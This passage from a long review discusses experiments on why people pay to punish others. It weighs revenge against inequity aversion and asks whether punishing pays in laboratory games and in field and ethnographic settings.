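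The theft made people more likely to punish only if it left the thief richer than the victim. Since the victim lost 20 cents in every case, Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that victims punished because they disliked having less than the thief, not because they wanted to retaliate for the loss.

Raihani reached a different conclusion in a larger version of the same game. Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge*, recruited 4,912 Americans. Some victims could reduce the other player's earnings by three times what they paid to punish, and others only by the amount they paid. The table shows what share of potential victims punished.

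| | At 1:3 | At 1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| There was no theft | 4% | 3% |
| The theft did not leave the victim behind | 19% | 6% |
| The theft left the victim behind | 34% | 10% |

A wish to level payoffs cannot explain why 19 percent of victims punished thieves who were no richer than they were. Those victims most often chose the harshest punishment available, which put them ahead of the thief or further ahead. But many victims did care about being behind. At 1:3, those who had less than the thief were more likely to punish, and they most often chose exactly the amount needed to equalise payoffs. They were about as likely to choose that amount when it cost three or four times as much as the smallest punishment, so they were not simply choosing the cheapest option.

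The fall from 34 to 10 percent could mean that most of these victims punished only when it could close the gap, or that they punished less because it cost more. At 1:1, the same harm costs three times as much, so even people who want revenge may punish less. Victims who were not behind had no gap to close, and their rate of punishment fell by about the same proportion, from 19 to 6 percent. Some of them may have been competing for a lead, but the higher price is a simpler explanation.

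Bone and Raihani suggest two reasons why the 2012 experiment did not find revenge. It included people in India as well as the United States, and people in the two countries may punish differently. The theft may also have felt smaller, because people pay most attention to the first digit of a number, and a fall from $0.70 to $0.50 looks smaller than a fall from $1.10 to $0.90. A third possibility is that the experiment missed revenge by chance. With 280 potential punishers in six conditions, it could have missed a difference as large as the one between 4 and 19 percent.

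### Being behind without being robbed

In both experiments, people fell behind only if their partner had robbed them. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, points out that the experiments therefore cannot show whether people punish inequality itself. He told 309 Americans that another player had taken 20 of their points, destroyed 20 of their points, or gained 20 points at nobody's expense. They could then deduct 30 points from that player for free. The other player did not exist, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

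| What the other player did | Punished if the other player was still poorer | Punished if they were now equal | Punished if the other player was now richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the participant's points | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed the participant's points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Gained points at nobody's expense | 19% | 14% | 18% |

In the last column, the other player ended up 20 points ahead in both cases, but 63 percent of participants punished a player who had destroyed their points and only 18 percent punished one who had gained points harmlessly. Being behind greatly increased punishment when the other player had taken points, but made no difference when that player had done no harm. Inequality may therefore matter mostly because it makes an injury feel worse.

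Each of these percentages comes from only about 35 people. Punishment was free, so the results show what people would like to do, not what they would pay to do. A lead of 20 points was also worth only five cents.

*The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, published in The Conversation, describes an experiment in which Paul Deutchman, Raihani, McAuliffe and another colleague tested the same question with real partners and thousands of participants. In some games, one player could steal from the other. In others, one player could give the other some money at no personal cost, and if the first player refused, the money disappeared. A refusal could leave the second player with less than the first, even though nobody had taken anything from them.

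Victims paid to punish thieves, as in the earlier games. People were also more likely to punish a partner who refused to give if the refusal left them with less than that partner. Deutchman and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2021 paper, *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion*.

Even the weaker effect may not be a pure dislike of inequality, because refusing someone a free gift is unkind, and may seem especially mean when that person has less. Better evidence that people dislike inequality comes from experiments in which nobody has treated anyone badly. In one from 2007, which Marczyk describes, Dawes and colleagues gave the members of each group random sums of money and let them pay to raise or lower one another's incomes. People mostly took from the richest members and gave to the poorest. Marczyk objects that they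 may have expected the richest to be ungenerous and punished them in advance. That is possible, but it does not explain why some participants in Yu's experiment paid to take money from partners whom a computer had made richer.

People do not always stop punishing once payoffs are level. Marczyk cites an experiment by Houser and Xiao in which punishers paid a fixed fee and could then do as much harm as they liked. They most often punished so heavily that they ended up ahead. In Bone and Raihani's experiment, victims had to pay for each additional bit of harm, and they more often stopped at equality. People may tend to stop there when going further costs them more.

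### Six games and 2,010 people

Most of these experiments put different people in different situations, so they cannot show whether the same people want both revenge and equality or whether some people want revenge and others want equality. To distinguish these possibilities, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, recruited representative samples of 1,014 people in the United Kingdom and 996 in the United States and had each participant play six games.

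In each game, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. Participants said in advance whether they would punish in either case, so everyone made twelve decisions. Punishing cost 10 pence and took 30 from the other player, except in game D, where it took only 10.

| Game | What was different about it | Payoffs after a theft, in pence |
|---|---|---|
| A | The thief was still poorer | Participant 50, thief 30 |
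| B | The theft made the players equal | Participant 50, thief 50 |
| C | As in B, but a computer decided whether to steal | Participant 50, other player 50 |
| D | As in B, but punishment was at 1:1 | Participant 50, thief 50 |
| E | The thief ended up richer | Participant 50, thief 70 |
| F | The thief robbed a third person | Participant 100, thief 90, victim 50 |

Claessens and colleagues worked out in advance which decisions each motive should produce, and counted the people whose twelve decisions all matched.

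| Strategy | Games in which it requires punishing a theft | People who matched it exactly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | None | 873 | 43.4% |
| Egalitarian | E, F | 136 | 6.8% |
| Avoid being behind | E | 129 | 6.4% |
| Norm-enforcing | A, B, D, E, F | 24 | 1.2% |
| Deterrent | A, B, D, E | 15 | 0.7% |
| Revenge | A, B, C, D, E | 11 | 0.5% |
| Competitive | A, B, C, E, F, and the same games without a theft | 4 | 0.2% |
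| Seek to be ahead | B, C | 2 | 0.1% |
| Antisocial | None, but punishes in every game without a theft | 0 | 0% |
| No exact match | | 816 | 40.6% |

Of the 321 people whose punishment matched a strategy, 265 followed one of the two strategies that reduce inequality, and 50 followed a deterrent, norm-enforcing or revenge strategy. Claessens and colleagues conclude that people punish more often to make payoffs equal than to change anyone's behaviour.

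Some participants punished antisocially, targeting players who had stolen nothing, but none did so consistently enough to match the strategy of punishing only people who had done no harm. Participants punished such players about as much at 1:1 as at 1:3, as Bone and Raihani's participants had, which suggests that most were not trying to get ahead. Falk and colleagues' defectors, by contrast, almost stopped punishing at 1:1.

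People who gave more weight to others' payoffs in a separate task were more likely either never to punish or to punish in the egalitarian way. Participants' explanations of their own behaviour matched the norm-enforcing and egalitarian strategies reasonably well, but did not clearly match the deterrent one. In Zurich, by contrast, deterrence was the motive that people reported accurately.

### How the coding affects the result

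Some of the strategies' names are misleading. To count as an avenger, a participant had to punish the other player even when a computer had chosen the theft, but most people who want revenge would presumably spare someone who had made no choice. A participant who punished everyone who deliberately stole from them, and nobody else, would count as "deterrent", even though there was nobody to deter in an anonymous one-shot game. Someone who cared only about deterrence should never have punished in these games, and would count among the 873.

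Renaming the categories would not change the result much, because the deterrent and revenge strategies together had only 26 followers. A more serious problem is that both required people to punish in game D, at 1:1. In Bone and Raihani's experiment, victims who were not behind were only about a third as likely to punish at 1:1 as at 1:3. If participants here were equally sensitive to the price, about two thirds of those who wanted revenge would have failed to match either strategy. The norm-enforcing strategy also required punishment in game D, but the two that reduce inequality did not. Tripling the 50 people in the three categories to allow for this gives 150, still fewer than 265 but no longer a small minority.

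Many people who followed the inequality-reducing strategies may also have been retaliating. In these games, as in the earlier ones, nobody fell behind without a theft. Someone who thinks a theft is serious enough for revenge only if the thief ends up richer would punish only in game E and count as avoiding being behind. Someone who wants to enforce a rule against robbing people who end up poorer would punish in games E and F and count as egalitarian.

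The categories also exclude people with two motives. Claessens and colleagues report that some participants punished every theft in all six games. Someone who took revenge for their own losses and also defended other victims might do this, at least if they treated a computer acting for a player the same as the player. But these participants matched neither the revenge strategy, which requires ignoring the theft from a third person, nor the norm-enforcing strategy, which requires ignoring the computer's theft.

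Requiring twelve exact matches excludes people who follow a strategy but make a mistake. Someone who slips in 5 percent of decisions has only a 54 percent chance of matching their strategy all twelve times. Claessens and colleagues allowed for such slips in a statistical model that used everyone's decisions. Never punishing was still the most likely strategy, followed by the egalitarian strategy, then norm enforcement and seeking to be ahead. Avoiding being behind was no longer prominent. When they added a strategy of punishing only in game F, which many participants had used, the egalitarian share fell and avoiding being behind rose again. The ranking therefore depends partly on which strategies the researchers include.

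Another concern is that only 62 percent of participants said they believed their decisions had real consequences for others. People who doubted this had little reason to pay for punishment, whatever their motive, so some of the 873 might have punished if they had believed it. Claessens and colleagues reply that people tend to behave similarly in real and hypothetical games. The price probably also put people off. Of those who never punished, 72 percent said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free, although participants overall showed little agreement with that statement.

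### Why the studies disagree

Raihani co-wrote four of these papers, which in turn explained punishment by levelling, by both levelling and revenge, mainly by revenge, and by levelling again. The behaviour itself changed much less. In experiments by Bone and Raihani, by Marczyk, and by Claessens and colleagues, people were more likely to punish someone who had robbed them, and more likely still if the thief ended up richer. Researchers call this revenge or inequity aversion depending largely on what they compare it with.

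Raihani and Bshary concluded from earlier studies that punishment responds at least as much to inequity as to losses. Part of their evidence was Raihani and McAuliffe's 2012 experiment, which could not separate the effect of having less than someone else from the effect of being robbed by someone richer. In experiments by Marczyk and by Deutchman and colleagues, where people could end up with less without being robbed, inequality had little or no effect on punishment.

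Bone and Raihani's results suggest how common the two motives are among American victims. At 1:3, 34 percent punished a thief who ended up richer than they were, and 19 percent punished one who did not. If the same kinds of people took part in each condition, more than half of those who punished the richer thief would have punished him anyway. The rest would have punished a thief only if he ended up richer. This is hard to reconcile with levelling as the main motive, but it also shows that revenge depends on more than the size of the loss.

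Differences in design do not fully explain why the experiments' results differ. About 60 percent of the cooperators in Falk and colleagues' experiment paid to punish when it cost them as much as it cost the target, compared with at most 10 percent of Bone and Raihani's victims. Students who have just cooperated with one another in a laboratory may care more about a betrayal than strangers online care about losing 20 cents.

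### How to separate the motives

To separate revenge from a desire for equality, an experiment would have to vary the harm a partner does independently of the gap in payoffs. Some participants would lose money to a partner but still be ahead, and others would fall behind a partner who had done nothing to them. In each case, either the partner or a computer would choose the outcome. People who wanted revenge would punish deliberate harm whether or not it left them behind, while people who wanted equality would punish anyone who had more than they did.

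The experimenters could also offer a way to level payoffs without hurting anyone. Suppose a victim has 50 pence and the thief has 70. The victim can either pay 10 pence to make the thief lose 30, which leaves both with 40, or accept 20 pence from the experimenter, which leaves both with 70. Anyone who wants only equality and money should take the 20 pence. A victim who punishes instead ends up with 30 pence less than by accepting, as does the thief, and must want the thief to suffer or learn something from the loss.

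To test for deterrence, experimenters would tell only some of these thieves about the punishment. The thieves who were told would then play with the same victim, with a stranger or with nobody. Victims who wanted to protect themselves would spend more on punishment when they were going to meet the thief again. Those who wanted to uphold a norm would also spend more when the thief was going to meet a stranger. If victims spent just as much to punish a thief who would learn about it but never play again, this would suggest that they wanted him to know for its own sake.

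## Does punishing pay the punisher in the long run?

If the desire to punish evolved because it deters, punishing must usually have helped punishers more than it hurt them. To look for this benefit, researchers have asked whether punished people behave better afterwards, whether groups earn more when their members can punish, and whether the punishers themselves earn more. The answers can differ, because when a fined free rider starts contributing, most of the benefit may go to people who didn't pay for the fine.

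### Who wins when pairs can punish

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people from colleges around Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After every round, each pair had a 0.75 chance of playing another, so they could always expect about three more. When a pair's game ended, the computer matched each player with someone new. Some players could only cooperate or defect, while others could also punish.

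| Choice | Effect on the player | Effect on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +2 or +3, depending on the version |
| Defect | +1 | −1 |
| Punish | −1 | −4 |

The option to punish raised cooperation from 21.2 to 52.4 percent of decisions when cooperating gave the partner 2 units, and from 43.0 to 59.7 percent when it gave 3. Average earnings did not change significantly in either version, because punishment destroyed about as much as the extra cooperation created. As the table shows, cooperating creates 1 unit for the pair in the first version and 2 in the second, defecting creates nothing, and punishing destroys 5. In the first version, the extra cooperation added about 0.31 units per decision and punishment destroyed 0.38, although players chose it only 7.6 percent of the time. In the second, the extra cooperation added 0.33 and punishment destroyed 0.29.

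Players who punished more earned less, and in the first version none of the top five earners ever punished. Bad luck could have explained this, since someone who keeps meeting defectors will earn little and also have more reasons to punish. Dreber and colleagues therefore calculated how often each player punished immediately after a partner's defection, a rate that doesn't rise just because a player meets more defectors. Players with a higher rate still earned less. The most successful players tended to answer defection with defection.

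The check makes bad luck a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. A partner who defects five times in a row is more provoking than five partners who each defect once, so the players with the worst partners may also have punished at a higher rate. Players also chose whether to punish, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that lowered their earnings, so a correlation among players cannot show what punishing caused. Nor can it show what the threat of punishment was worth, because if people cooperated out of fear, players who never punished benefited too.

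The payoffs also made punishment a poor investment. Answering a defection with punishment instead of defection cost a player 2 units. If the punishment turned mutual defection into lasting cooperation, the player could expect to gain 3 units in the first version and 6 in the second. Punishing therefore paid only if it raised the chance of such a change, compared with defecting, by more than about 67 percentage points in the first version or 33 in the second. According to Dreber and colleagues, punishment typically failed to restore cooperation, and some players started a fight by punishing a partner who had done nothing wrong.

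Punishment is more useful in a larger group, where a player who stops contributing because of a defector also hurts everyone who cooperated.

Dreber and colleagues conclude that costly punishment is maladaptive in games of cooperation and may have evolved for other reasons, such as coercing people into submission and establishing dominance. Their results are evidence against the idea that punishment evolved to promote cooperation, but they don't directly support the dominance explanation. All the players were anonymous and equally powerful, and new partners knew nothing about their past behavior, so nobody could build up a position of dominance.

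### Do punished defectors reform?

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, most players contributed more after being punished. Raihani and Bshary object that such analyses often ignore how much the rest of the group contributed. Many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Since cooperators do most of the punishing, a free rider who is fined has usually just seen others cooperate, and may be responding to their cooperation instead of the fine. Someone who gave nothing also cannot give less next time, so any change in their contribution has to be an increase.

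An experiment in London by Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) separated the two influences. The 120 participants played in pairs, each playing two games of 50 rounds. In each round, they chose to cooperate, defect or sit out, and then decided whether to punish, so they could cooperate and punish in the same round. Each unit spent on punishment removed 4 units from the partner if the punisher was a "strong" player and 1 if the punisher was "weak". Players who had defected cooperated in the next round 48 percent of the time if their partner had cooperated, but only 10 percent of the time if their partner had also defected. The next table shows what punishment by a cooperative partner added.

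| Who had defected | Cooperated next if unpunished | Cooperated next if punished |
|---|---|---|
| A weak player | 43% | 35% |
| A strong player with a weak partner | 59% | 61% |
| A strong player with a strong partner | 71% | 22% |

Punishment had no discernible effect in the first two rows and was associated with much less cooperation in the third. Players were also more likely to sit out the next round after being punished, which protected them without requiring them to cooperate.

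Players in this experiment could only cooperate fully or not at all, so those who had already decided to cooperate could not respond to a fine by giving more. A follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, let players choose how much to cooperate and still found that punishment had no discernible effect. In the two-round trust game of *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, punishment made matters worse, most of all with people who had returned enough in the first round for their partner to profit.

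These results are good evidence that a cooperative partner accounts for much of the apparent effect of punishment. They are weaker evidence that punishment itself does nothing, because the experimenters did not assign punishment at random. If people save punishment for partners who have defected many times, they will mostly punish those least likely to change, which could explain part of the fall from 71 to 22 percent.

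### Fifty rounds, with and without retaliation

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that most experiments were too short for punishment to repay its cost. They tested this with 207 people in fixed groups of three (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). The players knew their public goods game would last either ten rounds or fifty. Each token contributed paid half a token to every member, and each token spent on punishment took the usual three tokens from the person punished.

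In the ten-round games, the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens per round but lowered earnings by 4.7. In the fifty-round games, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. The longer games gave players time to recover their early losses, and they also changed how people played from the start. People who knew they had fifty rounds ahead contributed more and punished less in the first ten rounds than people in the short games did. Average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when players had no future rounds to consider.

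According to Reason's *Spare the Rod, Spoil Society*, Gächter, Renner and Sefton concluded that punishment makes groups and individuals better off in the long run because its costs "become negligible". They also thought their result supported the theory that competition between groups favoured punishment.

However, their players could punish only once per round and did so anonymously, which made revenge difficult. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether the gain would last if players could retaliate. In the experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played for 30 periods in fixed groups of four. Some groups could not punish, and others had a single anonymous punishment stage. In the remaining groups, players could see who had punished whom and keep punishing until everyone stopped or could no longer continue. They also kept the same identification numbers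 throughout, so they could take revenge in a later period.

In this game, each token contributed creates 0.6 tokens for the group, while each punishment point destroys 4, including the token the punisher spends. Each point must therefore raise contributions by almost seven tokens to make up for the loss. The next table shows these gains and losses relative to groups that could not punish, in tokens per player per period, calculated from Engelmann and Nikiforakis's averages and rounded.

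| | Gain from extra contributions | Loss from punishment | Net effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous punishment, periods 1–15 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Anonymous punishment, periods 16–30 | 6.2 | 1.2 | +5.0 |
| Retaliation possible, periods 1–15 | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| Retaliation possible, periods 16–30 | 4.8 | 3.2 | +1.7 |

Players contributed similar amounts whether or not they could retaliate. The main difference was that punishment fell by about 70 percent from the first half of the game to the second when it was anonymous, but by only about 25 percent when people could retaliate. The gain of 5.0 tokens was statistically significant, but the gain of 1.7 tokens was not.

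This does not show that retaliation always cancels the benefits of punishment, because each version had only ten groups, and two feuding groups did most of the extra punishing. In the last five periods, the groups that could retaliate earned 3.2 tokens more than those that could not punish, but neither this difference nor the difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment was statistically significant. Retaliation seems to make the long-run gain from punishment unreliable, because a few unending feuds can use it up.

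Groups may also do well if everyone can judge the punishers. In Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight*, some players in a 15-period game could see who had punished whom, in the current and earlier periods, and punish anyone in response. These groups contributed and earned more than groups with one anonymous punishment stage. A second chance to punish did harm only when players were told only who had punished them in that period and could use this only to retaliate. In Denant-Boemont and colleagues' experiment in Rennes, contributions fell despite full information, so the record of past behaviour may have been important.

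For punishment to pay in the long run, people must also know who deserves it. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long public goods games in which players saw one another's contributions accurately or with errors. With accurate information, harsher punishment raised both contributions and earnings. With errors, punishment of the usual strength lowered earnings even in the long run, and very severe punishment only brought them back to about the level without punishment.

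### When people choose to live with punishment

If punishment makes groups richer, people should want to join groups that allow it. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach reported in 2006 that people do, but their experiment had only 84 participants. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Participants played in sets of twelve for 30 rounds. Each round, they chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then contributed to a project shared only within that community. Members of the sanctioning community could then punish or reward one another. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the recipient, and each unit spent on reward gave the recipient one.

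In all seven laboratories, people in the sanctioning community earned less than the others at first but more later. By the last round, their lead ranged from 1.3 tokens in Oxford to 8.9 in Zurich. The results from five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings could have been due to chance, and only 64 percent of the Oxford participants chose sanctions in the last round, compared with 97 percent in Zurich.

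People who chose sanctions may have been more cooperative to begin with, which could explain part of the difference between the communities. By the end, the few people in the other community were contributing an average of only 1.3 to 3.4 tokens out of 20. Rewards may have helped as well. Members could not recognise one another from round to round, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups in which people can take revenge.

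In every laboratory, members who received more punishment raised their contributions more in the next round. Lo Iacono and colleagues controlled for the rewards these members received, but not for how much others had contributed. Conditional cooperation could therefore explain part of this result, as it could in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

### 360 versions of one game

These studies differ in length, group size, information and much else, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the public goods game at once. It tested 360 versions with 7,100 people recruited online, pairing each version that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for up to 30 rounds.

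Two waves of experiments measured earnings on a scale from 0, where nobody in the group contributes, to 1, where everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

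The effects of punishment varied widely around the averages. In one cluster of similar games, punishment raised earnings by 43 percent, from 0.56 to 0.80, and in another it lowered them by 44 percent, from 0.78 to 0.44. In the second wave, which ran each version several times, the effects ranged from a 29 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. These extremes probably exaggerate how much the true effect varies. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation came from real differences between versions and the rest from chance.

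They then built a statistical model from the first wave and used it to predict earnings in the second. The model explained 53 percent of the variation in earnings, while the average forecast of 53 experts explained 2 percent. To see which features the model relied on, they scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error |
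|---|---|
| Whether players could talk in a chat window | 60% |
| Whether players' money started in the common fund or in their own account | 18% |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% |
| Whether players could also reward one another | 4.6% |
| How much a target lost for each coin spent on punishing | Almost none |

Punishment consistently did more good when players could talk. They may have used the chat to agree on what everyone should contribute and whom to punish, which would make arbitrary punishment and revenge less likely. Starting the game with the money in the common fund helped when players could withdraw part of it, but did harm when they had to withdraw all or nothing.

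Longer games increased the benefits of punishment only when players could talk. This seems to conflict with the Melbourne results, where groups with anonymous punishment did better as the game went on even though nobody could communicate. Talking may therefore make a long-run gain more likely without being necessary for it. It is also surprising that the strength of punishment had no effect, since Ambrus and Greiner found large effects. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave.

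Revealing who had punished whom was also among the 14 features, but not among the six most useful for prediction. This doesn't mean that retaliation is harmless, because each round had only one punishment stage and a punished player had to wait until the next round to retaliate.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

In the chain-store game, the chain store profits most from a threat when it never has to carry it out. Some evidence suggests the same is true when people can punish free riders.

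In *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2008) hid all punishment from the players until the end of the session. Players still cooperated, so they must have been responding to the punishment they expected, or to the knowledge that others expected it. The expectation was correct, because people went on punishing even though it could not influence anyone until the session was over.

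The London experiment supports the same conclusion. Being punished did not make defectors more cooperative, but players cooperated more with partners who could harm them more. Weak players cooperated 77 percent of the time with strong partners and 70 percent with weak ones. For strong players, the figures were 84 percent with strong partners and 78 percent with weak ones. The prospect of a heavy fine seems to have increased cooperation modestly.

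A threat may also work by reassuring people who already want to cooperate. Raihani and Bshary describe an experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Wladislaw Mill in which the threat of punishment increased the number of free riders. Total contributions still rose, because conditional cooperators gave more. They apparently expected the threat to deter free riding, though it did not.

If the threat of punishment deters much of the defection that would otherwise occur, Dreber and colleagues' comparison of players may be misleading. A player who would have punished any defector but never met one counted as a non-punisher, and may have been among the highest earners.

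### How much of the return reaches the punisher

*When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) uses calculations and simulations to show that in repeated group games, punishers can gain more from the extra cooperation than they lose by punishing, even though group members who don't punish also benefit. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that even modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation.

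Suppose that in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's game, one of two contributors spends 5 tokens to fine a free rider, who then contributes all 20 tokens in each of the next ten rounds. Each contributor receives an extra 10 tokens per round, so the punisher ends up 95 tokens better off and the other contributor 100. The 5-token difference matters much less if the two contributors compete with people from many other groups than if they compete mainly with each other.

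In the example, fining the free rider is profitable if the chance that it makes them reform is more than one in 20. If the free rider is certain to spend 5 tokens on retaliating first, the chance has to be more than one in five. Both are much lower than the one third or two thirds that punishment required in Dreber and colleagues' short encounters. An effect this small would be hard to detect in the experiments on whether defectors reform, so those experiments do not show that punishing is unprofitable in a long relationship.

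Nobody has yet shown that people's inclination to punish matches these returns. The students in Krasnow and colleagues' experiments tended to cooperate with cheats they had punished. But their partners were computer programs, so the experiments could not show whether real cheats would have treated them better after being punished.

Punishment may also lose some of its effect when people can see that the punisher profits from it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports experiments in which bystanders could take money from people who had decided how much to share. In one experiment, 668 people played 12 rounds, and in some rounds the bystanders received a bonus for punishing. People cooperated less when punishers earned a bonus, even after seeing whom the punishers targeted. The paper's explanation is that a fine no longer clearly signals disapproval if the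 person imposing it gets paid.

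## Do laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory?

Someone who catches a colleague cheating can complain, tell other people, stop cooperating or look for another job. In most punishment experiments, participants can only pay to reduce the cheat's earnings or do nothing. Critics suspect that people, especially bystanders who have lost nothing, punish in these experiments partly because they have so few other options.

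### Bystanders who could also give

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, list five faults in the usual game in which a bystander can fine a dictator for giving a recipient too little. Bystanders can only punish or do nothing, so any mistake they make adds to the punishment. The recipient learns what the bystanders did, so they may punish to make a good impression. Bystanders usually say in advance how they would respond to each possible division, and may guess that the experimenters want harsher answers to meaner divisions. Answering in advance also means predicting their own anger, which people do badly. Finally, people who report anger tend to report envy too, so researchers who ask only about anger can mistake envy for anger.

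Pedersen and colleagues tried to remove all five faults at once. They told 315 students at the University of Miami that they were playing with two other people, although a computer made the others' decisions. Each player started with $5. One player, the dictator, took either $4 or nothing from another, the recipient. The student was either the recipient or a witness. In the next round everyone got another $5, and the student could give some of it to the former dictator, do nothing, or pay to reduce the dictator's money by four times what the student paid. No other player would see the choice, and the instructions never mentioned punishment.

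Of the 61 victims who lost $4, 21 paid to punish, and 13 of them took at least $4, enough to cancel the dictator's gain. Of the 65 witnesses to such a theft, 11 paid to punish and only two took that much. The witnesses judged the theft as unfair and as wrong as the victims did, but they were hardly angrier than people who had seen no theft. These witnesses envied the dictator, who now had $9. Other witnesses, who started with $9 themselves, felt less envy.

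Pedersen and colleagues' conclusion that witnesses did not punish on behalf of strangers is a little too strong. About one in six witnesses paid to hurt a dictator who had done nothing to them. The statistical test measured whether witnesses took money from the dictator on average, so those who gave money offset those who took it. Still, victims were twice as likely to punish and did so much more severely.

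The researchers also asked other people to imagine being in the game. The table shows how many took at least $4 from an unfair dictator, or said they would.

| | Victims | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Students who played | 21% | 3% |
| Online participants who imagined playing | 21% | 16% |
| Students who imagined playing | 9% | 6% |

The online participants expected to punish almost as much for a stranger as for themselves. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that wrong predictions like these could explain why earlier experiments found so much third-party punishment. But the online participants were older than the students who played, and may have differed from them in other ways. Among students, the difference between 3 and 6 percent could easily be chance. The students did overestimate their anger. On a scale from 0 to 5, those who imagined witnessing the theft rated their anger 1.43 on average,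 compared with 0.53 among those who saw it.

The experiment changed everything at once, so it cannot show which fault matters most. An audience is probably not the whole explanation, since some observers in Crockett and colleagues' experiment punished in secret, but those observers had no way to be generous instead.

Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough found a similar pattern with insults in *The Unresponsive Avenger* (2018). People insulted by a stranger became angry and punished the stranger. People who saw a friend insulted did the same to a lesser degree. Those who saw a stranger insulted became slightly angry but generally did not punish. We would not expect this if people enforced a rule against insults regardless of who the victim was. The result for friends fits the deterrence theory better, since someone who mistreats your friends may also threaten you, but people may simply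 care more about their friends than about strangers.

### Strangers who drop litter

Field experiments show that some people do enforce norms against strangers. For *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (2014), Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach had actors drop litter in front of members of the public in Germany. Some bystanders confronted the litterer, although they could hardly expect to meet that person again. Others refused to help when the litterer needed it. Bystanders were less likely to confront the litterer when they had the chance to withhold help. People who confronted a litterer gained no obvious reward, because other strangers treated them no better for it.

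In a 2016 experiment, the same researchers varied how serious the littering was. Punishment in the laboratory usually increases with the offence, but people in this experiment were no more likely to confront worse offenders or refuse to help them. They were more worried that worse offenders would retaliate. This fear is reasonable, because someone who flagrantly breaks a rule in public may not take criticism calmly. In a typical public goods game, a player pays the same fee to fine a free rider whether that person is gentle or violent. People in the street may therefore care as much about the norm as people in the laboratory, but face a risk of retaliation that players in such games do not.

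### Cheaper ways to punish

In *Reciprocity* (2012), the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala distinguishes two readings of punishment experiments that researchers often conflate. What he calls the narrow reading is that the experiments measure people's motives, while the wide reading adds that they reproduce the process that sustains cooperation in the real world. Guala accepts the narrow reading but finds almost no evidence for the wide one. Experiments in remote villages don't provide that evidence, because the researchers still bring the game and its rules with them.

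Few records allow a count of punishments, but the anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of the Kalahari. Most were only verbal. Punishers suffered some negative consequence in 8 percent of cases, counting the loss of a friend or group member. Physical confrontation occurred in 2 percent and never caused a serious injury. None of the cases that went badly for the punisher was about sharing or economic free riding. Wiessner thought her data gave some support to strong reciprocity, while Guala thinks punishers suffered almost no material loss.

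People can also punish without confrontation. In Natalie Henrich's study of Chaldeans in Detroit, a community with roots in Iraq, people openly criticised one another over small matters such as recycling but dealt with serious offences by gossiping. Gossip could ruin a reputation, and the target did not know whom to blame. When the anthropologist Frank Marlowe asked the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, what they did about lazy or stingy people in a camp, they usually said they moved away.

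Guala's most detailed case comes from Colin Turnbull's 1961 book about the Mbuti of the Congo. The Mbuti hunted by setting nets in a long arc while women drove animals towards them. One man, Cephu, secretly moved his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. On the way home the others criticised him behind his back and the young people made fun of him. At a meeting that evening, another leader suggested that if he was too important to be their equal, he could leave. Cephu's three or four families were too few to hunt alone, so he apologised. The others took all the meat from his family's huts, even from the cooking pot, but one of them later brought him food.

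The Mbuti did Cephu real harm, but no one gave up much to do it or faced him alone. They also kept the meat, whereas the money that players take from a free rider in an experiment usually goes to no one. The punishers were victims rather than disinterested bystanders, because Cephu had reduced everyone else's chance of catching something.

Several researchers who replied to Guala objected that he counts punishers' losses too narrowly. Gabrielle Adams and Elizabeth Mullen point out that people trust malicious gossips less, and that employees who report wrongdoing often face bad evaluations or dismissal. These losses are real, but strong reciprocity requires that punishers lose more than they gain, and nobody has measured the gains. A hunter who helps to shame a cheat, for example, may get more meat for years afterwards.

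Yoella Bereby-Meyer suggests that costly punishment also seems rarer in ordinary life because people are often unsure whether a neighbour has cheated. In the laboratory, players usually know exactly what everyone did. When experimenters hide the total sum in an ultimatum game, responders accept lower offers, because a small offer might be a fair share of a small sum.

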